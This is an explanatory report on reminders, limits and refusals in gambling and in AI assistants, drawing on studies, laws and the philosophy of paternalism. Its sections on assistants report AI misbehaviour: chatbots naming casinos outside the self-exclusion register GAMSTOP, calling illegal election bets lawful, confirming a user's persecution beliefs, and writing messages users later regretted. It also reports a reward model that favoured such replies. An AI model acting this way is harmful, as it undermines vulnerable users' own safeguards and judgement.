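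The autonomy objection is harder to answer. If acting in someone's best interests means overriding what they want, a fiduciary assistant might refuse to recommend a vape to an adult who has decided to buy one. Erickson would let the assistant provide such information and refuse only egregious requests, but accepts that the line is hard to draw. It depends on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects other people. Companies could also make their assistants refuse more often because they fear being sued for breaching the duty.

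A narrower duty of loyalty would avoid much of this problem, because a company could meet it without deciding what is good for users. The company could answer the question about vapes but could not take a secret payment to recommend a brand. It could let people use its assistant as much as they like, as long as it didn't make leaving harder. Under such a duty, DraftKings could have let Pearson keep betting, but it probably could not have given him the $1,250 in credits less than a week after his break. Disclosure alone would protect users less. Pearson and Early both knew that DraftKings profited when they lost, and the VIP host who offered the credits had also said he would send Pearson responsible gaming reminders.

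## Tests of reminders, limits and refusals in AI assistants

Since August 2025, OpenAI has added break reminders, quiet hours and extra protections for teenagers to ChatGPT, but it has published no figures on whether they change how much people use it. No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of such restraints, like the trials at Norsk Tipping and Paf. The available evidence comes from companies' checks of their own models, tests of what assistants refuse, and experiments with limits on phone and video use.

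### Break reminders and quiet hours in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example of the first reminder, a pop-up that tells users they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither clearly means "stop", so clicks alone would be a poor measure of how many people took a break.

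In *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, a writer for the technology site 9to5Mac doubted at the time that the pop-ups would work and wanted to see data. Sixteen months later, OpenAI still hasn't published any. The gambling evidence gives little reason for optimism, since nearly all slot players kept playing after seeing a pop-up.

OpenAI has gone further with teenagers, announcing more frequent reminders for them in July 2026 in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). A month later it launched a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places people in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Low uptake, which weakened many voluntary gambling tools, is therefore not a problem for the reminders.

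Teenagers get a reminder after using ChatGPT for 90 minutes within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The reminder also stresses that ChatGPT is an AI and that they don't have to answer it straight away, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

Teenagers or their parents can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when it starts in a mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving a finished answer. Outside Study Hours, ChatGPT can still redirect a teenager who seems to be using it to skip the work on an assignment. Of these three features, only Quiet Hours are binding like a deposit limit.

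Parental controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that a parent sends an invitation and the teenager has to accept it. If the teenager later unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent. The notice may deter some teenagers more than a waiting period would, because they can expect to be questioned at home. It doesn't stop them from using a different assistant.

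OpenAI has not reported how many families have linked their accounts or set quiet hours, or what teenagers do after a reminder. It could easily measure all of these. Suppose that 10% of teenagers who get no reminder stop within five minutes of the 90-minute mark, compared with 11% of those who get one. A randomised trial would need about 15,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this would be a small study for the company, though a large one for a university.

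### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published much more about what ChatGPT writes than about what its users do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that trained the model to respond better to signs of distress. One aim was to reduce emotional reliance, where someone becomes attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

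OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unwanted responses about emotional reliance by roughly 80%. Clinicians who reviewed 507 responses to difficult conversations found 42% fewer unwanted answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. An automated test rated 97% of the new model's responses as acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.

These figures come from different conversations and comparisons, so they don't contradict one another. But the clinicians' figure probably deserves more trust, because OpenAI defined a good response, trained the model to give it and then built the automated test. The clinicians still disagreed fairly often. Across the mental health topics, two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response between 71% and 77% of the time.

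A better response may also leave the user's behaviour unchanged. Norsk Tipping's customers gambled about as much after completing a mandatory quiz as they had before. Someone who depends on ChatGPT may likewise read a kind suggestion to call a friend and keep typing. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find out. The same publication mentions OpenAI's break reminders but doesn't report their effect.

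It isn't clear that less time with a chatbot would help most people. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they discussed, then measured loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. People who used it for longer each day had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomise time spent, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the harm.

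However, participants chose how long to spend, so the trial did not test the effect of time. Loneliness may lead to long conversations, result from them, or both. The kind of conversation, which a timer cannot detect, also mattered. At moderate levels of use, personal conversations went with more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The trial also excluded anyone who reported being under 18, the group that now gets the most reminders.

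### Laws that require reminders

In October 2025, California adopted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires a company to show a clear notice to any user it knows is a minor, at least every three hours while a conversation continues. The notice must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

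California's companion chatbot law requires less for adults. A company has to tell them they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, according to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The law doesn't explain how to apply that test, so Skadden suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway.

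In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of the law that would have required a notice for every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. It would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging heavier use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it. The final law kept the regular reminders only for minors and dropped the rule on encouraging use. Unlike that rule, reminders don't restrict what companies do to keep people talking.

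Three hours is also long enough that a teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening, or more than 17 hours a week, might never be owed a notice. OpenAI's 90-minute rule would cover that pattern of use. Both rules are weaker than Norsk Tipping's break, which locks the player out for 15 minutes.

California's law will provide little evidence on whether reminders work. Companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and these reports include the number of times chatbots referred users to crisis services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That number depends on how many users are in crisis and how readily the software refers them, so a rise could be good or bad. The number of minors who stopped chatting after a reminder would be easier to interpret, especially if companies varied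 the timing of reminders at random.

### Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine

In an opinion paper of February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the "not human" part of such notices may fail or do harm (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Studies of people in relationships with chatbots show that they become attached even though they already know the chatbot cannot feel anything. Laws such as California's and New York's are based on the assumption that remembering this will make people less attached.

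Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even strengthen their attachment to it. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A repeated notice could therefore remind a teenager why it feels safe to share a secret with the chatbot.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't real, so a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation could make them feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less risk in ordinary conversations and want research into when to show reminders.

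Their first point is fairly convincing, because telling people something they already know is unlikely to change much. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative. It combines findings about attachment, confiding and sadness, but none of that research compared people who received reminders with people who did not. The argument also barely addresses people who are confused about what they are talking to, who could find a plain statement useful.

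California's notice combines a reminder that the chatbot is a machine with a suggestion to take a break, so a study of the whole notice could not show which part mattered. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to see one message, the other, both or neither. In companion apps, they would need to measure distress as well as time spent, because a notice could shorten a conversation by upsetting someone.

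### Limits people set on their phones and videos

Tools that help people limit their own phone use are closer to an assistant's restraints than gambling limits are, because the user risks time instead of money. Designers have to decide how strict to make such a tool, because people may delete one that never lets them exceed their limits. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which stricter tools generally cut screen time more. It also describes HabitLab, whose users tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones.

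Lukoff and colleagues built an app for watching YouTube videos and tested three versions. "Explore" filled the home page with recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. "Focus" opened with a search box, hid recommendations and stopped after each video. "Switch" let people move between the two at any time.

The 46 participants were Americans who wanted more control over their YouTube use, and they spent a week with each version. After many of their sessions, they rated from 1 to 7 how much in control they had felt, how satisfied they were, and how well the session fitted their goals.

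| Version | Median minutes in the week | In control | Satisfied | Fitted their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People preferred Focus to Explore even though they spent about 24% longer in Focus. They started fewer videos there but watched more of each one. The researchers' earlier survey of 606 YouTube users helps explain this preference. About half of the changes people wanted concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos, and only 37% were about spending less time. A timer wouldn't help with the first kind of goal. ChatGPT's Study Hours are closer to Focus, since they change what the assistant does without reducing the time people spend with it.

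Participants rated Switch highest, even though it was the easiest commitment to abandon. But its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction, and everyone used Switch last, when they knew the app well and the researchers were paying them the most. Explore was also deliberately irritating, which made the other two look better.

The experiment is weaker evidence on how strict a limit should be, because no version had a time limit. Focus removed temptations but never locked anyone out. The extra minutes in Focus may also have replaced time on YouTube itself, which Lukoff and colleagues didn't record. The experiment does suggest that people may welcome a restraint that removes distractions and that they can turn off when they want to browse.

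Limits that people can adjust often stop restraining them. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, studied Detox, an iPhone app that people install to control their phone use. It blocks social media for a short time after a period of continuous use, and users choose the length of both the period and the block. Of 472 people who still opened Detox every day in November 2024, 252 (53%) had switched off the limit on continuous use or set it too high to take effect.

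The app randomly chose 138 of the 252 people and invited them to restore the limit, suggesting a one-minute block after ten minutes of use. Sixty-three (46%) accepted. The researchers then measured how many people in each group reached their limit on an average day.

| Group | People | Reached their limit, week before | Reached their limit, week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 63 | 29.7% | 58.5% |
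| Declined it | 75 | 26.9% | 17.9% |
| Everyone invited | 138 | 28.2% | 36.4% |
| Not invited | 114 | 38.8% | 31.3% |

Peña-Albert and colleagues put the effect at 36 percentage points, but they compare only the people who accepted the invitation with those not invited. This reintroduces selection bias, because the people who accepted had already been choosing shorter periods of use than those who declined. The fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited. By that comparison, the invited group was about 5 points higher afterwards, or 16 points after adjusting for its lower starting point.

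The "before" figures are also odd. These users supposedly had no working limit, yet roughly three in ten reached one on an average day, so some must have changed their settings during the week.

The benefit faded quickly. After two weeks, the group that had accepted began to reach the limit less often, and within about a month it reached the limit about as often as the people who had received no invitation. The figures also don't show that anyone used their phone less. A person reaches the limit by scrolling for ten minutes, so the measure shows that the limit was active, and it would rise if people scrolled more.

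Uptake was far higher than in the Australian betting trial, where messages persuaded fewer than 1% of people to set a limit. But Detox users already wanted help, and they saw the invitation in a daily check-in that they had to complete before opening the apps they had chosen to restrict. Developers should expect much lower uptake if an assistant offers a limit to all its users. For the limit to last, the assistant would probably also have to ask again, perhaps every few weeks.

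### Requests for casinos outside the self-exclusion register

An assistant can also weaken restraints that people have set elsewhere. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test by the newsroom Investigate Europe. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat and Meta AI for online casinos in ten European countries, in the local language.

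Three-quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed casinos. This was to be expected for some requests, such as those for casinos that don't ask for proof of age, but assistants also recommended unlicensed sites to people who had asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT named ten casinos, all on the regulator's blacklist.

The most worrying request was for casinos not covered by GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion register. All seven assistants named some. A person who makes that request has quite possibly joined the register and now wants to get round it, so the wording is a warning sign. Harriet, the woman in the British focus groups, had to search for such sites herself, but an assistant could have named them for her.

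The assistants responded differently when reporters asked for gambling sites outside self-exclusion schemes or without identity checks. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed companies in every country, and Grok presented the lack of restrictions as an advantage. ChatGPT listed casinos outside GAMSTOP but told players to do their own safety checks. In France, Copilot listed casinos without identity checks while warning of fraud and saying it did not encourage their use. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed companies, though not when reporters asked about GAMSTOP.

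A warning attached to a list of sites probably does little for someone with a strong urge to gamble, who can ignore it and use the names. Refusing to name the sites would at least make the person look elsewhere, but one company's refusal achieves little if its competitors answer. Even if each of the seven assistants independently refused half the time, someone who tried them all would get an answer from at least one more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.992).

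Microsoft and OpenAI replied to the reporters, while Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X did not. Microsoft said that Copilot draws on various websites, has several layers of protection and encourages people to check its sources. OpenAI said that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour and had done so here, offering "factual information and lawful alternatives". OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the lists the reporters describe, unless the company counts a list with a warning as a refusal or was referring to other ChatGPT replies.

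Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, blames the training data. Illegal gambling companies publish huge amounts of promotional text, and models learn from it. This could explain why some replies sounded like advertisements, but not why the assistants differed so much. That difference suggests that companies can do something about the problem.

The "three-quarters" figure depends on which questions the reporters chose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users receive such recommendations. The newsroom also didn't give a rate for each assistant, and nobody knows how many people have gambled on a site because an assistant named it. Even without a precise rate, the GAMSTOP result shows that in March 2026 none of the seven companies had reliably blocked an obvious request from people trying to escape a ban they had chosen.

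### A question about betting on an election

Assistants may also fail to mention a restriction that they can describe correctly when asked. Texas makes it a crime to bet on elections. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested whether five chatbots would tell a Texan this. They ran each one ten times on free accounts with no history. In one conversation they asked whether betting on elections is legal in Texas. In a separate one they wrote that they lived in Austin, wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, and needed to know the odds and where to place the bet.

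When Prem and Kshirsagar asked five chatbots about the law, all five mentioned the Texas ban every time. When the researchers asked where to bet, 48 of 50 replies directed them to a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts on future events. Of the 50 replies, 37 presented this as a lawful way to bet, and fewer than half mentioned the ban. When the researchers then asked about restrictions, the chatbots discussed the law but generally still endorsed the markets.

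The law is less clear than it looks from these numbers. Prediction market companies argue that federal rules apply to them instead of state gambling laws, and appeals courts have disagreed about similar sports contracts. Prem and Kshirsagar think Texans should treat the ban as in force until a court rules otherwise. Calling such a bet lawful therefore isn't clearly false, but someone about to risk a criminal charge would want to know that the question is unsettled.

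Commercial ties could be only part of the reason the chatbots directed users to markets. The two markets that came up repeatedly have announced deals to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, but the other 20 runs used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for which Prem and Kshirsagar mention no such deal. Only two of the 50 runs failed to direct the user to a market, so at least 18 of those 20 did. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots were asked where to bet, not whether to, and answered that question.

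A company could question its model about self-exclusion, addiction or betting bans, get perfect answers, and still release an assistant that rarely mentions them when they matter. Tests of restraints therefore need to use the requests people make when they want to do something risky.

### Conversations that weaken people's own judgement

The harms discussed so far are fairly easy to recognise, but an assistant can also gradually take over decisions that a person would rather make alone. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used software that summarises and rates conversations without showing them to researchers, and checked for three risks: that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values.

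The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (fewer than 1,500 in this sample). About one in 300 conversations (about 5,000) showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

In some of the conversations Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them when to send them, and users came back dozens of times for more. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether the severe cases came from many people or from a few who returned repeatedly, a distinction that matters a lot here, as it did with gambling losses.

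The software rated the potential for harm, and usually nobody could see what happened afterwards. In a few cases, people reported that they had acted on conspiracy theories Claude had supported, or that they regretted sending messages it had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may sincerely want to hand over decisions. Still, the ratings are a problem for any company that uses them to judge a restraint. Users may give a higher rating to an assistant that writes a message for them than to one that asks "What do you think you should do?", even if a week later they regret sending the message.

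Ratings can also shape the model itself, because companies train it on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a model used in Anthropic-style training to score possible responses. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more risk of weakening the user's judgement. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback.

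A restraint can weaken judgement too. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that replaces a person's values with its own risks disempowering them, even with good intentions. Telling someone to leave a partner "for your own good" would be an example. OpenAI's approach to such questions is to have ChatGPT help people weigh the arguments without giving a verdict, though 9to5Mac points out that a user who dislikes a reply can ask again. OpenAI could test this approach by randomly varying how directly ChatGPT answers and asking people a month later whether they stand by their decision.

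## Whether it is justified to restrain people for their own good

A restraint can work and still be wrong, because it may stop an adult from doing something that harms nobody else. Philosophers discuss this worry as paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1971) defined the term roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A compulsory loss limit is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the gambler from himself, but not if it is to protect his children.

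Few real rules have only one purpose. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law because injured riders might have to live at public expense. People can defend gambling limits in the same way, by pointing to unpaid debts and broken families. That defence does not apply to a gambler with no debts or family, so any case for restraining him has to rest on his own good.

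### Mill's objection and its exceptions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Friends may argue or plead with a man who is ruining himself, but nobody may compel him to stop.

Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's rule. The first is that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care more about them, so outsiders who interfere will probably get it wrong. He points out that this supports only a presumption against interfering, since outsiders will sometimes know better. The second is that being able to choose is valuable even when the choice is bad, so someone who gambles away a month's savings has still done something valuable by running his own life. This argument explains why Mill made his rule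 absolute.

Mill thought that people must be free to gamble, but could not decide whether they should be free to run a gambling house, because the owner profits from encouraging others. He was firmer about alcohol. He said sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty. By the same reasoning, a state could stop DraftKings from sending bonuses to customers who have just taken a break, because that rule restricts the company and leaves customers free to bet what they like.

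He was much less willing to restrict the customers. He opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, since this would inconvenience everyone because of the few who drank too much. The same objection could be made to a compulsory deposit limit.

But Mill allowed exceptions. If a man starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Researchers describe gamblers who have lost track of time and money in similar terms, so even Mill might have accepted a 15-minute lockout after an hour of play. The exception would not cover a monthly limit that still binds the same person when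 he is calm.

### Choices that are less than voluntary

Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned Mill's exceptions into a general test. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and acts without pressure or compulsion. It is less voluntary the more the person is misinformed, excited, drunk, driven by a neurotic compulsion, or too young to reason well. Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of view soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also allows overriding fully voluntary choices.

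Feinberg illustrates the test with patients who ask a doctor for a harmful drug. One patient wrongly believes it is safe. The state may refuse him because he does not mean to take a harmful drug. Another knows the risk but thinks the pleasure is worth it. If his choice harms nobody else, the state should generally not interfere, unless the risk is so extreme that it casts doubt on whether he is choosing freely.

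Gamblers differ in similar ways. A woman who expects to lose £40 a week and considers it a fair price for her evenings is like the second patient. A man who keeps betting because he thinks a win is due is more like the first, as are the frequent sports bettors who wrongly expected to break even. But the obvious way to help these gamblers is to correct their mistake. Feinberg argues that the state should constantly remind smokers of the medical facts, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but not ban them.

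A third gambler understands the odds perfectly, wants to stop and cannot. More information won't make his choice to gamble fully voluntary, so the soft paternalist has the strongest case for restraining him.

The test could justify far too much restraint if regulators applied it strictly, because hardly any choice is fully voluntary. Feinberg limits it by protecting even nonvoluntary choices unless there is good reason to think them dangerous, so a drunk man may walk home along a safe road. Feinberg also insists that anyone examining a choice should ask whether it is really the person's own, not whether it is wise.

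Affordability checks, like those in the Netherlands, test whether customers can afford their losses, not whether they are gambling freely or understand what they are doing. A rich man with a severe compulsion could pass, while a poor woman who knows exactly what she is doing could fail. The checks may still prevent a lot of harm, but a government that relies on them is not practising soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense.

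### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

Self-exclusion seems to avoid the objection entirely, because the gambler asked for it. Philosophers usually discuss such cases through the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* uses such cases to show that people sometimes benefit from having fewer options, although they normally want more.

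Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse to untie Ulysses, because he wanted to guard against changing his mind. But Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since the later one has heard the song that the earlier one only knew about.

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) observes that people normally want to be able to act on their future wishes, but sometimes try to prevent it. A traveller who expects to want a late film would normally book a hotel room with a television, but an unusual traveller asks for a room without a television precisely because he expects to want the film. Someone who sets a deposit limit is like this second traveller.

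In a note, Schelling reports Elster's suggestion for choosing between the two selves, which is to treat the one that plans ahead as the authentic self. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. This test fits Tom, who sets his limit before playing and wants to break it at ten at night. It fits Harriet less well, since finding casinos outside the register also took some planning. People can also plan carefully for bad ends, as someone with anorexia may do.

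Schelling doubts that one of a person's conflicting selves is always the authentic one. Both may be authentic, and then the problem is how to treat them fairly. He also notices that his own thinking is biased, because he writes only when he is awake and the self that would rather stay in bed never gets to argue its case. Regulators and researchers are presumably calm when they design gambling limits, so they may undervalue an evening's play for the same reason.

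If the problem is fairness between a person's earlier and later selves, what each stands to lose matters more than which wish came first. When the casino stops Tom at ten o'clock, he loses part of an evening and can play again tomorrow. If it lets him go on, he may spend months paying off his losses, which favours the limit. The same reasoning can favour the later self. Suppose a woman loses £30 at bingo, bars herself for five years in a fit of disgust, and then finds that she has cut herself off from most of her friends. Her wish to return deserves more weight than Tom's wish to gamble another £50.

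Schelling lists other dangers of promises that people cannot take back: circumstances change, emergencies arise, and the wrong self may act first. Time limits reduce these dangers, and British and Swedish gamblers can choose exclusions of a few months rather than years. Mill opposed enforcing a contract to become a slave because, he wrote, nobody can be free "not to be free". Giving up casinos for six months surrenders far less freedom, and it may leave a person freer to do everything else.

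In 1982 American law did not enforce promises that people made to themselves. Schelling imagined people having themselves barred from casinos, with officials circulating their photographs. National registers now do much the same electronically. He worried most that employers, judges or spouses might pressure people into binding themselves "voluntarily". The Swedish interviewee who needed an exclusion to apply for debt relief had roughly this experience. Creditors may have good reason to ask for an exclusion, but it is then partly imposed by them.

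A short delay avoids much of the difficulty because nobody has to decide which self is right. If the person still wants the same thing after 24 hours, they can have it. Schelling observes that a mandatory delay defeats an impulsive self that takes control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait.

### The Reno model and its critics

Gambling policy has its own version of the dispute. In 2004 the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer set out what became known as the Reno model. The model holds that the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs enough information to make it properly. Companies and governments should therefore explain the odds, warn of the risks and offer help, but should not intrude without good reason.

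Public health researchers reply that this puts the burden on the wrong party. Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued in 2017 that the model had encouraged governments to focus on individual gamblers' behaviour while neglecting dangerous products and the conduct of the companies selling them. On this view, asking a customer to gamble responsibly on a fast slot machine is like asking drivers to be careful in cars with bad brakes, and the machine should be changed, for example by slowing it down or capping the stake.

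The Reno model depends partly on the assumption that information helps people gamble as they would choose to on reflection. Researchers have tested this assumption, and Norsk Tipping's mandatory quiz barely changed its customers' gambling. Defenders of the model could answer that these customers understood the facts and chose to continue, which is their right. That is a reasonable reading for most of them, who lost little, but it is much less convincing for someone who keeps trying to stop and failing. Feinberg's test requires freedom from compulsion as well as knowledge, and the Reno model mainly provides knowledge.

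The critics' argument is also incomplete. Companies may deserve most of the blame for gambling harm, but that doesn't settle whether the state may restrict a customer who knows the risks and wants to play, and a cap on stakes restricts her too. Mill's distinction between sellers and buyers helps. Bans on targeted bonuses, misleading displays and marketing to people who have excluded themselves take nothing from her that she has much reason to want. Caps on what she may bet or lose restrict her own choices, so they need a further argument.

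### Rules that help people who err and cost others little

Colin Camerer and four colleagues, writing in 2003, offered an argument of this kind under the name "asymmetric paternalism". A rule is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. Their examples include default settings, clearer disclosure and cooling-off periods for some purchases. Leaving aside the expense of running it, such a rule is worthwhile if:

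share of people who err × benefit to each > share of people who do not err × cost to each

Camerer and colleagues would also count changes in companies' profits. That makes gambling limits hard to justify, because if a limit saves a customer £100, the company receives £100 less. The gain would then have to come from the harm that the saved money prevents, such as debt or distress. A regulator could reasonably give less weight to revenue that depends on customers' mistakes.

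Companies can try to reduce the burden on other users by restraining only those who appear to be in trouble. How well this works depends on how rare trouble is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are in trouble, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The company would then restrain 40 users who are in trouble and 95 who are not.

| | In trouble | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
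| Users | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 135 people flagged, 95 (about seven in ten) are fine. The detector is fairly good, since a person in trouble is eight times as likely to be flagged as someone who is fine. But there are 19 times as many people who are fine, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Whether that matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. For the restraint to be worthwhile, the 40 people in trouble must gain at least as much in total as the other 95 lose:

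average benefit needed = (95 ÷ 40) × cost to each person who is fine ≈ 2.4 × cost

The table applies this to three restraints. The costs are invented and represent what a person who doesn't need the restraint would pay to avoid it.

| Restraint | Cost to each person who is fine | Total cost to the 95 | Average benefit each of the 40 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | £0.10 | £9.50 | £0.24 |
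| Day's delay | £3 | £285 | £7.13 |
| Month's block | £40 | £3,800 | £95 |

A warning is easy to justify. If it stops only one in a hundred people in trouble, and each person it stops avoids £50 of harm, the average benefit per person in trouble is 50p, about twice what is needed. But it would probably help none of the 40, so a warning can be justified and still be almost useless. If a day's delay stops one in five and also saves each of them £50, the average benefit is £10, which is also enough.

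The block could pass as well, because £95 may be a small part of what a month of heavy gambling costs someone. But if half of the 40 move to another site and gamble as much as before, the other half must gain £190 each. The block also burdens 95 people, who get nothing in return, to help 40 others. Dworkin would object to this even if the gains outweighed the losses. He proposed that in paternalistic laws it is "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". The block falls far short of that standard, since it wrongly restrains more than two people for each one it might save.

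Repeated checks wrongly flag more people. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag 72% of the people who are fine at least once in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as night-shift workers who gamble at 4 a.m. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but they would have more reason to complain.

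A company can do better by using the flag only to decide whom to call. Suppose staff call all 135 people before restraining anyone, and clear 80% of those who are fine but also 10% of those in trouble. That leaves 19 people who are fine and 36 who are in trouble. About two-thirds of the people the company then restrains are in trouble, compared with three in ten before. This is close to Feinberg's idea of interfering briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. It also fits Dworkin's other principle, which would require the state to use the least restrictive measure that achieves its aim, even at considerable expense.

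The assumed 80% may be too high. In the survey of German slots players, 27% reported gambling problems on a three-question screen, but Auer and Griffiths found no link between players' answers and the amounts they had deposited or bet, or any other measure in their accounts. Three questions are a crude test, and the records came from one company, so players with problems may have lost their money elsewhere. A detector that uses only those records would also miss losses at other companies.

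### What gamblers think of compulsory limits

Many gamblers approve of compulsory limits, at least after the limits take effect. Norsk Tipping surveyed its customers in November 2016, a month after it introduced an overall loss limit, and 79% of the 2,352 who answered felt positive about the limit. In earlier focus groups, most online players had opposed compulsory limits as patronising.

Approval was lower among people at greater risk, but still high. It was 82% among customers the company's software rated as low risk, 75% at medium risk and 67% at high risk. About a third of respondents had reached their own, usually lower, limit that month, and 74% of them felt positive about the cap. However, fewer than one in ten invited customers answered the survey, and people angry with the company may have been less willing to do so.

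German players were less enthusiastic about the €1,000 monthly deposit cap, which 62% viewed positively and 21% negatively. Those who disagreed with the cap had deposited significantly more in the previous 30 days than those who agreed.

People can easily support a limit they never expect to reach. Only a quarter of the Norwegian respondents and 36% of the Germans thought the maximum was relevant to them. The Germans may also have been unsure what they were judging. Although 60.5% of them said they had reached the maximum deposit limit, account records showed that only 7.6% had deposited €1,000 with the company in any month. Some could have reached the limit by using several companies, since it applied to deposits across all of them. Others may have been thinking of a lower limit they had set themselves.

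These surveys are good evidence against the claim that gamblers generally resent compulsory limits. They also suggest that for many people a limit would not override anything they want. Dworkin saw no theoretical problem in restraining a smoker who wants to stop but lacks the willpower, since this imposes nothing the smoker rejects. But he noted a practical problem, which is that only some smokers want such help.

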